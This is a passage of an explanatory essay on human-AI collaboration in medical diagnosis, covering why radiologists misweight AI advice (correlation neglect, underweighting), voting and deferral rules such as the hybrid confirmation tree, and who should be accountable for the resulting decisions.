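The radiologists didn't get that gain. The average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they did respond to it, but their average distance from the panel's verdict did not change significantly. They also took 4% longer. The clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%.

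That benefit is real but small, because the average distance was only about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference standard may also make the history look more useful than it was. The panel had read the history too, so a misleading one could have brought a radiologist's assessment closer to the panel's without bringing it closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other standards, including one based on the other participants' answers, but those standards were all opinions too.

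The AI's average effect was close to zero because it helped on some cases and did harm on others. When it gave a probability near zero, radiologists who saw it did better than those who did not, but when it gave a middling probability, they did worse. Someone who used the AI's output correctly could not do worse on average with it, because she could always ignore it.

### Comparing radiologists with an ideal reasoner

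To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays both with and without the AI. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's together, which gave an estimate of what an ideal reasoner would have believed. They then described the radiologists' actual beliefs with this equation:

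log odds with the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log odds without the AI

For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. In the version that best fitted the radiologists, b was 0.26, d was 0.87, and the likelihood ratio was the one the AI's output would have for somebody with no information of her own. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight and treated its output as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

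Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI's output, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the AI's evidence is all new to her, she should raise her estimate to 69%. With the fitted weights, she raises it only to about 35% (ignoring a constant in the fitted equation), which is far too low. But if she had already noticed most of what the AI picked up, its output might add a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. She should then raise her estimate to just 23%, so 35% is too high.

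A radiologist who sees an AI's estimate can even adjust her own in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have the abnormality, she puts this patient's chance at 60%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. The AI normally gives a higher figure when an X-ray looks this suspicious, so 30% should make her less confident. But she may become more confident, because 30% is well above the usual rate.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as separate evidence pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 21.5% of assessments. In those, seeing the AI increased the distance between the radiologists' assessments and the panel's verdict by 0.043. The distance fell by 0.111 in another 24.7%, where this error should have done no harm, and rose by 0.033 in the remaining 53.8%, where radiologists might overshoot. Weighted by how common each group is, these changes cancel almost exactly.

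Some of this pattern could be due to ordinary inconsistency. The breakdown depends on the radiologist's unaided reading, and a radiologist who gives an unusually confident answer once will probably be less confident on a second look, with or without an AI. Agarwal and colleagues tried to correct for this when fitting the equation. The problem does not affect the finding that middling AI predictions made radiologists worse, because that analysis sorts cases by the AI's output alone.

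### Why good advice can hurt

Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that people whose only mistake is to underweight the AI never do worse on average with it, because they adjust their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. The best candidate explanation is correlation neglect.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out how much damage it can do. In their model, a person estimates an unknown number from her prior knowledge, her own evidence and an AI's estimate. The precision of each is one divided by the variance of its errors, so evidence with a precision of 4 is worth four independent pieces with a precision of 1. The overlap is the share of the AI's information that she already has. If she knows how accurate the AI is but treats all its information as new, her expected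 squared error is

1/T + 2 × overlap × AI's precision / T²

where T is the sum of the three precisions. Suppose her prior knowledge has a precision of 1, her own evidence 4 and the AI 1. Without the AI her expected error is 1/5, or 0.20. With it, T is 6, so the error is 1/6 + 1/36 = 0.194 if half the AI's information repeats hers, and 1/6 + 2/36 = 0.222 if all of it does. She breaks even at an overlap of 60%.

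| Overlap | Ideal reasoner | Counts shared evidence twice | Counts it twice, but gives the AI a quarter of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.184 |
| 50% | 0.190 | 0.194 | 0.193 |
| 60% | 0.193 | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.202 |

Accurate advice can hurt a person's judgment if she mistakes it for new evidence. If her prior knowledge and her own evidence amount to five equally good estimates, the best she can do is average them. When the AI's information overlaps completely with hers, its advice only repeats one of the five. If she counts it as a sixth, she gives that estimate and its error twice the weight of the others. She will also be overconfident, because she thinks she has six pieces of evidence instead of five.

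The last column applies the formula to someone who makes both of the radiologists' errors. When overlap is high, giving the AI too little weight prevents most of the damage from ignoring the overlap. A hospital that persuaded its radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about overlap, could therefore make them less accurate. The same persuasion would help if the AI's information were mostly new to them.

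Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as it keeps using the same kind of information. In the example above, with an overlap of 80%, the AI would help her only if its precision exceeded 3. Above about 4.4, the AI alone would do better than she would with its help.

These thresholds assume that she knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are. They also depend on the size of the overlap, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring that in real tasks to future work. The model is good evidence that double counting can make useful advice harmful, but a hospital can't use it to determine whether its own software has this effect.

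### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists' neglect of the AI with algorithm aversion. The term comes from a 2015 article by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported nearly the opposite, that people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, and called it algorithm appreciation.

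These findings can be reconciled, because someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still give it too little weight against her own opinion. Experts are more likely to underweight the advice, since those in Logg's experiment discounted advice from any source. Open distrust may explain little of this, as only 16% of the radiologists who answered a survey after Agarwal's experiment thought the AI was inaccurate.

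People can also underweight an AI because they overrate their own judgment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had members of the public judge whether statements were true, using probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants gave the AI's predictions about the right weight but relied too heavily on their own impressions. The radiologists gave their own readings roughly the right weight but gave the AI too little. Telling people how accurate the AI is might help the radiologists, but the participants in this study would need to learn how inaccurate their own judgments were.

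The same person can rely too much on a machine in one case and too little in the next, without changing how she weighs its opinion. For example, a radiologist with the fitted weights might see an AI output that has a likelihood ratio of 9 and whose evidence is all new to her. If she initially gives the AI's answer a 50% chance of being right, the output raises that to 64%, so she will accept the answer even when it is wrong. If she starts at 15%, she should move to 61%, but she gets only to 28% and rejects the answer even when it is right. This may be why planted errors mislead so many specialists who, on average, give machines' opinions too little weight, since an unsure specialist has only a weak opinion of her own to set against the AI's.

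### When pairs beat the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, or 0.64 standard deviations), but slightly worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

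The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), although still better than people alone. In one set of experiments with the same participant pool and an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
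| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. That fits the bird result, where people must have accepted the AI's corrections and rejected many of its mistakes. But a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so much of the pattern could also be explained more simply if people generally give advice too little weight. Doing so hurts accuracy only a little when they are the better judge, and a lot when the AI is. People and the AI may also have made more similar mistakes on hotel reviews than on birds.

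The comparison is slightly unfair to pairs, because in a small experiment the partner who scores higher has often been lucky. It also mostly covers tasks where people choose from a fixed set of answers. On tasks where they created something, such as text or images, pairs did better on average than either partner alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. More importantly, the experiments are old for this field. As AI improves, pairs will probably do worse than the AI alone on more tasks.

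Diagnosing prostate cancer seems to be one of those tasks. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to decide from MRI scans whether patients had clinically significant cancer. The correct answers came from biopsies, not a panel's opinion. On the first 75 cases, radiologists were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time. On a later set of 100 cases, radiologists with the AI were right 69.6% of the time and the AI alone 76.0%.

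A majority vote of Chen and colleagues' eight assisted radiologists got 55 of the first 75 cases right, compared with 52 for the AI. They report the difference as statistically significant, but their test drew samples of 400 answers when there were only 75 cases, which makes the result look more certain than it is. On the later set, the vote did slightly worse than the AI.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

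The most common proposal for reducing overreliance on an algorithm is to make people answer before they see the algorithm's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos called such measures cognitive forcing functions in 2021 and reported that they can reduce overreliance. However, people may then cling to their initial answers.

Chen's radiologists worked this way on the first 75 cases. They disagreed with the AI on an average of 22.6 cases and changed their minds on only 4.6, or about a fifth. The published figures imply that roughly three-quarters of those changes corrected an error. When the radiologists kept their own answer, they were right 44% of the time, so the AI was right 56% of the time. If they had followed the AI in all of those cases, each would have gotten only about two more of the 75 right, on average.

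The procedure also raised the median time per case from 123 seconds to 145, whereas radiologists who saw the AI's answer at the start took 116. As Pesapane's experiment showed, the procedure doesn't reliably stop people from giving up right answers. Its main advantage may be that somebody else can then combine the two answers, or measure how often each is right when they differ.

### Confidence figures and feedback

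Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the machine's confidence made no significant difference to how well pairs performed, even though it should help people judge when to defer. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw a probability for every case and did worse when it was middling. In the fact-checking experiment, a three-level signal (likely false, uncertain or likely true) worked about as well as exact probabilities, and both were better than no AI.

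Even when a person and a machine are both perfectly calibrated, knowing when to defer also requires knowing how accurate each is given what the other has predicted. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each put the probability of disease at 70%, both are well calibrated, and half of all patients have the disease. If their evidence is independent, the combined probability is about 84%. If they both noticed the same shadow and nothing else, it is still 70%. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes this point in general form.

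Feedback on past cases could in principle supply this information. Between two sets of cases, Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist her own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, her accuracy with its help, and how many of her changes of mind had been right. In the second set, they showed the AI's answer at the start of each case. On the 50 cases that appeared in both sets, the radiologists' accuracy with the AI's help was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, while the AI scored 70.0%.

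This experiment can't isolate the effect of feedback because the order of the steps changed at the same time, but it shows no sign of a useful improvement. On the later set, radiologists were right only 35% of the time when they overruled the AI, which lowered their accuracy by about six percentage points.

The feedback may have covered the wrong cases. A radiologist who changed her mind four or five times learned how those changes had turned out, but does not seem to have learned how often the AI had been right when she ignored it. A short table showing whether the radiologist or the AI was right in each kind of past disagreement would address underreliance more directly. To be reliable, the table would need many more than 75 cases, and answers from a source other than the radiologists themselves.

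### Withholding advice on some cases

If seeing middling predictions makes radiologists worse, a hospital could hide those predictions from them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which X-rays should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, one of the two main abnormalities they studied, the best policy sent at most half the cases to a radiologist, who usually read them without the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the policy that minimised errors also saved about $5 of the $10 that each reading costs.

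That policy was calculated from the experiment's data and judged against the panel's opinions, and nobody has tried it on new patients. It also considers one abnormality at a time. A radiologist who reads an X-ray for one problem may notice another, and a hospital would lose that chance when the AI decides alone.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used a first round of fact-checking to predict how accurate five policies would be, then tested all five on people. Each policy's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where its predictions were confident and left the rest to people, who saw the AI's probabilities. Hiding those probabilities made no detectable difference, but when people had to decide every case, hiding the AI's predictions made them significantly less accurate.

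So withholding advice did almost no harm there once the machine had decided the cases it could predict with high confidence. A court or hospital that requires a human decision in every case can't leave those cases to the machine, and if it hid every prediction, its staff would lose the confident ones too. It could hide only the uncertain predictions, but people might then learn that a missing prediction means a hard case, and change how they judge it.

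Software can also decide case by case whether to show people information. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns to show information only when it should reduce a person's expected errors enough to justify showing it. In two user studies, teams could do better when the algorithm chose than when people did, but the advantage varied between tasks. The results suggest this is partly because people may follow advice less when it arrives automatically than when they ask for it.

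None of these measures changes the overlap. Alex Moehring, who worked with Agarwal on both experiments, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could instead train AI to focus on information that people aren't already using. Amin and colleagues recommend much the same. Such a system might score worse on its own than one trained for overall accuracy, so a hospital that compared products by their standalone results would probably reject it. To choose well, the hospital would have to test each product with its own radiologists and count how many of the radiologists' mistakes it corrected.

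## Rules for combining divided experts with an algorithm

People often give a machine's answer the wrong weight, even after learning how accurate it is. A hospital or laboratory can collect each answer separately and combine the answers with a fixed rule instead of relying on people to weigh them.

### Weighted voting

Suppose that every voter answers yes or no, is right equally often whichever answer is true, and has independent errors. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule gives each vote this weight and picks the side with the larger total:

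weight = log(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

Adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. An expert who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1 and a weight of 1.10. Two such experts who agree have a combined weight of 2.20, the same as one voter who is right 90% of the time. A machine that disagrees with both of them should therefore be overruled unless its accuracy is above 90%.

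The machine needs much less accuracy when the experts are divided. If three of these experts split two to one, two opposing votes cancel out, and a machine that is right more than 75% of the time should overrule the majority. If two experts split evenly, the machine should decide if it is right more than half the time. Both thresholds refer to the machine's accuracy on contested cases.

Experts who share errors are also easier to outweigh. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, model this by having one voter copy another's answer on some share of the items and answer independently on the rest. For two equally accurate voters, that share equals their kappa. Applying the model to two experts who are each right 75% of the time gives these thresholds:

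| How often the second expert copies the first | Odds that they are right when they agree | Machine accuracy needed to outweigh them |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 20% of items | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 50% of items | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 80% of items | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| Always | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The table assumes that the machine's errors are independent of the experts' errors. If the machine instead copied the first expert on 30% of items, and the two experts were independent of each other, the threshold would fall from 90% to about 86%. It would fall because the machine can't have copied the first expert when it disagrees with her, and the answers it didn't copy must be more accurate than its overall accuracy suggests. When it agrees with her, its answer is weaker evidence because it may be copied.

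### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues propose a simple rule that needs no weights. One person and a machine answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. If each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)

human judgments per item = 2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)]

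Each of the three terms for accuracy covers one way to reach a right answer. With h at 75% and m at 80%, the terms are 0.60 for the first person and the machine both being right, 0.1125 for the two people being right and the machine wrong, and 0.15 for the machine and the second person being right and the first person wrong.

| Rule | Right answers | Human judgments per item |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 75% | 1 |
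| Machine alone | 80% | 0 |
| Majority of three people | 84.4% | 2.38 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 86.3% | 1.35 |

(The majority needs fewer than three judgments per item because the third person votes only if the first two disagree.)

The tree always gives the majority answer of the two people and the machine, so if their votes are independent, who votes last doesn't affect accuracy. If both people answered first and the machine broke ties, 86.3% of answers would still be right. But this order would take two human judgments per item, and the machine would cast the deciding vote on 37.5% of items, whereas in the tree a person casts it on 35%. The order can also change the answers if the last voter knows how the others voted. Someone choosing between a colleague and a machine may favour the colleague, as breast screening panels seem to have done.

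An organisation can also adjust the machine's threshold for returning a yes. If the machine always returns yes, the tree returns yes whenever either person does. With two people whose sensitivity and specificity are both 75%, this catches 94% of positive cases but clears only 56% of negative cases. If the machine always returns no, these figures swap. A cancer clinic can choose a setting between these extremes, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tumours, without retraining its doctors.

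### Tests on six datasets

Berger and colleagues tried the tree on six published collections of answers:

| Task | People | Gain over a majority of three people |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma in dermoscope images | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 points |
| Melanoma in other photographs | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 132 online participants | 7.9 points |
| Whether a defendant will be rearrested | 400 online workers | 2.3 points |
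| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 111 online workers | 10.4 points |
| World events, ForecastBench | 500 online participants | 4.5 points |

The tree also needed 28–44% fewer human judgments than the majority vote, and it beat even majorities of 15 people. These figures use the machine setting that worked best for the tree on each dataset, but the advantage remained when the researchers chose the setting on some cases and tested it on others.

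Only the two melanoma datasets involved specialists. They are also useful because laboratory examination of the tissue had established the correct diagnoses. But the researchers combined answers that people had already given, so nobody in any dataset knew they were breaking a tie. A dermatologist who knew that a colleague and a machine disagreed might have answered differently.

The machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. The two can differ only when both people disagree with the machine, so the machine must have been right more often than wrong in those cases. If errors were independent, the machine in the earlier example would have to be more than 90% accurate for this to happen. Shared errors help explain why it can happen at a lower accuracy. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more similar to each other's than to the machine's.

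Berger and colleagues give several reasons for keeping people in the decision. People prefer to trust other people with decisions that have serious personal or ethical consequences. Laws such as the EU's AI Act, along with professional guidance, call for accountability and transparency. AI systems can also be biased or fail unexpectedly. Under the tree, every final answer is one that at least one person gave independently.

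One argument against the tree is that it adds errors, and it adds more as machines improve. If people are right 75% of the time and the machine 95%, the tree is right only 91.9% of the time, so it gives about three more wrong answers per hundred items than the machine alone. Letting people overrule the machine to guard against unexpected failures is worthwhile only if they correct more errors than they introduce. In these six datasets, pairs of people who overruled the machine introduced more errors than they corrected. People might do better when the machine's material has changed, as with the poor photographs of the Dikika fossils. The datasets don't test this, but researchers could do so by blurring or relighting some of the melanoma images and repeating the comparison.

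The human approval is also a weaker check than it sounds. When the first person and the machine agree, nobody reviews their answer, and that person may never have considered why it could be wrong.

### Mixed groups of physicians and language models

Groups that combine people and algorithms can be more accurate than an algorithm alone when their errors differ enough. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had given 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave a ranked list of five diagnoses.

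To combine the lists, the researchers scored each diagnosis 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied each score by the weight of the physician or model that listed it, and added the results. Suppose a physician lists gout and then infection, while a model lists infection, arthritis and then gout. If both have a weight of 1, infection scores 1.5 and gout 1.33, so the group's first choice is infection.

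The weights were learned from a fifth of the cases. A member's weight increased when that member was right and others in the group were wrong. In a group of three, the increase was 2/3 for being the only one right, 1/3 for being one of two who were right, and zero if all three were right. This rule rewards members for correcting the others' mistakes, which overall accuracy does not measure. The physicians shared a single weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

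The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians. Even so, one physician and one model together did better than either alone. Physicians failed to list the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models failed in 34–54%. But when a model missed the diagnosis, an individual physician had listed it 30–38% of the time, usually in first place. These figures imply that the best model and a physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases.

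When a physician and a model were both wrong, they also gave the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did. This matters more for open questions than for yes-or-no ones. Two dermatologists who are both wrong about whether a mole is cancerous must have given the same answer, but two doctors can give thousands of wrong answers about what is causing a fever. Wrong diagnoses therefore tend to be spread over many answers, so the correct one gathers more support. That may be part of why adding people improved on the machine here but not in the six datasets above.

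Zöller and colleagues think the gains are probably an upper bound for real clinics, because editors chose cases that were interesting to learn from. The case writers set the correct diagnoses, with approval from a board of physicians, rather than taking them from what later happened to the patients. The models are also old now. A newer model that missed 10% of the diagnoses would leave physicians far fewer errors to correct, and those errors might be in the cases that physicians also find hardest.

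### Combining a prediction with a person's error table

Other methods use a more detailed record of each expert. One, by Kerrigan and colleagues, needs a program that gives a probability for every possible answer and a table showing how often the expert gives each answer when a particular one is true. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe the rule:

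combined probability of an answer ∝ program's probability × how often the expert says what she said when that answer is true

In an invented example, a program gives a mark on a bone a 50% chance of being a cut mark, 20% a tooth mark and 30% a trampling mark. An analyst classifies it as trampling. In the past she has said "trampling" for 10% of cut marks, 10% of tooth marks and 70% of trampling marks. Multiplying the program's probabilities by these rates gives 0.05, 0.02 and 0.21. Dividing 0.21 by the sum of the three raises the probability of trampling from 30% to 75%.

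This method is convenient because it doesn't require the analyst and the program to have classified the same marks. But it assumes that their errors are independent once the true cause is known. Suppose the program has already extracted everything useful from the photograph and the analyst has no other information. The right probability is then still 30%, and the formula's move to 75% is correlation neglect. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that when the program and the person use the same information, the combined probabilities become increasingly miscalibrated as the program approaches the best possible one. Improving the software could therefore make the combination worse unless somebody also changes the rule.

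### Deciding who should answer

A system can send each case to either the person or the program, whichever is more likely to be right, instead of combining their answers. If accuracy is all that matters, it should defer to the person whenever her chance of being right exceeds the highest probability the program assigns to any answer. This rule requires an estimate of her accuracy on similar cases.

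Nalisnick and colleagues show that this becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible to do perfectly when she uses information that the system can't observe. Suppose a program is right 70% of the time for a group of patients. A physician is right 95% of the time when she finds a telltale sign during the examination, which happens with half of them, and 55% of the time otherwise. She averages 75%, so a system that can't detect the sign should send her every patient. Sending her only the patients with the sign would raise accuracy to 82.5%. She could report when she finds it, but she would have to judge her own accuracy well.

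### Testing whether experts add anything

Before choosing a rule, a hospital might check whether its experts' opinions add information beyond its algorithms' predictions. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose sorting cases into groups in which no algorithm of a chosen kind can usefully predict the answer. If the experts' opinions still predict the answer within a group, the experts are adding information.

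Alur and colleagues applied this to eight algorithms and three radiologists checking 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But in a group of 148 patients, about 30% of the total, all eight algorithms classified every patient as having the condition, while the radiologists correctly ruled it out for some. The researchers conclude that the radiologists did better than every algorithm on this group.

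They used a measure of correlation, which gives a score of zero to anyone whose answer is always the same. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not, so the algorithms, which diagnosed it in every patient, were right about 106. The three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. The first radiologist cleared 35 patients, 18 of whom were healthy. Her answers contained information, but letting her overrule the algorithms would have corrected 18 errors and created 17.

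The reference standard was also the majority opinion of five other radiologists who had seen the same images, so some of the apparent extra information in the test could reflect habits that radiologists share.

Emergency physicians treating gastrointestinal bleeding are a better example of experts whose accuracy was unimpressive but who knew useful things that the risk score missed. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) report on 3,617 patients. Physicians admitted 86% of them, and only 55% of their decisions to admit or discharge were right in hindsight. Admitting only patients with a risk score above 7 would have been right for 79%, but it would have sent home 27% of those who went on to need urgent treatment, be readmitted or die. The physicians sent home only about 1% of that group.

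These physicians had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 24%, so their decision to discharge someone has a likelihood ratio of roughly 24 in favour of the patient being safe. A weighted vote based on overall accuracy would almost ignore their decisions. A good rule would give little weight to "admit" and a lot to "discharge".

The results of these tests depend on which algorithms the researchers include. The emergency physicians added information to any small decision tree built from the score and its inputs, but a more complex program, or one that could read the physicians' notes, might already capture that information. A result from past patients also may not hold after the hospital changes its equipment or admission policy.

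### Looking for someone who will disagree

A person who doubts the software could ask the colleague most likely to share those doubts. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) tests two ways to find that colleague from past assessments. One trains a separate model of each expert and picks the expert whose predicted answer is furthest from the software's. The other estimates, for each expert, how the software's output would change if its training gave that expert's past answers slightly more weight, and picks the expert whose answers would move the output furthest toward the opposite answer.

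The comparison used six physicians' assessments of 98 colposcopies (magnified examinations of the cervix). The physicians had disagreed about roughly two-thirds of the cases. In those cases, the second method found a physician who disagreed with the software 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the first method, a difference of only about five cases. The second method also spread the requests more evenly among the physicians.

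Both methods assume that experts will keep judging as they have in the past. They also make the more serious assumption that disagreement is useful. The test measured whether the chosen physician disagreed with the software, not whether she was right, so a careless physician who disagrees often could score well.

Suppose a frequent critic of the software rejects 80% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones, while an ordinary colleague rejects 70% and 20%. The critic's objection has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the colleague's has a ratio of 3.5. The critic will object more often, but each objection should count for less. The critic may still be the better person to ask if the aim is to hear the strongest argument against the software before deciding.

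In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use software to make a shortlist of answers that contains the true one in, say, 95% of cases. Their rule then keeps only the experts whose first answer was on the shortlist and whose error tables suggest that they are probably right. In simulations with people's classifications of everyday images, this did better than choosing experts at random.

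Their method assumes that the experts' errors are independent and that accurate error tables already exist. The 95% is also an average, so a shortlist that contains the true answer for 99% of 900 easy items can miss it for 41 of 100 contested ones and still reach 95% overall. On those 41 items, the rule would discard every expert who was right.

### Who has to justify the decision

A rule for combining answers doesn't determine who is responsible for the result. In 2022 the ethicists Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" for physicians who use software as a second opinion. If the software confirms the physician's diagnosis, she can go ahead. If it doesn't, she must get another physician's opinion. Kempt and Nagel aim to use software as widely as possible while leaving people to resolve disagreements with it.

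The rule is attractive to physicians because a colleague who disagrees can explain why and answer questions, which software often can't do. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists, who were professionally and legally responsible for every decision, looked for ways to question the AI's output, often without success.

One objection is that the rule requires a further opinion only when the physician and the software disagree, so it misses the errors they share. If the physician is right 75% of the time, the software 80%, and their errors are independent, they agree on 65% of cases and are wrong in about 8% of those. If the software instead copied her answer on 30% of cases and was still right 80% of the time overall, they would agree on 76% of cases and be wrong in about 14% of those. The more errors they share, the fewer further opinions the rule requires and the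 more mistakes it misses. Sending a random sample of agreed cases to another physician would catch some of these mistakes and show how often the two make the same one.

The rule also gives physicians a reason to agree with the software, because they can avoid a delay by changing their answers to match. Many radiologists in Pesapane's experiment gave up correct answers even without that incentive. Physicians would therefore need to record their diagnoses before seeing the software's, and those first diagnoses would have to determine whether another physician sees the case.

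If the other physician makes the final decision, the rule works like the hybrid confirmation tree and has the same weakness. Two physicians who make the same mistake will overrule the software even when it is right. This matters little while the software is about as accurate as they are, but the rule becomes harder to defend as the software improves.

A hospital could instead leave the decision to the first physician and require her to justify overruling the software. But if she needs no reason to follow it, following it becomes the safe choice for her even when she has good evidence against it. Requiring a reason either way seems fairer, although it takes more time. She would have a good reason to follow the software if, for example, measurements showed that it had been right in 80% of similar disagreements, and a good reason to overrule it if she had examined the patient and found something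 that could not have been available to the software.

A physician usually can't supply the first kind of reason, because she sees too few disagreements to measure how they turn out, but she can supply the second. So it seems reasonable for the hospital to justify how much weight the software normally gets, and for the physician to justify departing from that in a particular case. This division matters because, under the two-point rule in the liver trials, a pathologist who is responsible for a score she was not allowed to reject has to answer for a decision someone else made when writing the rule.
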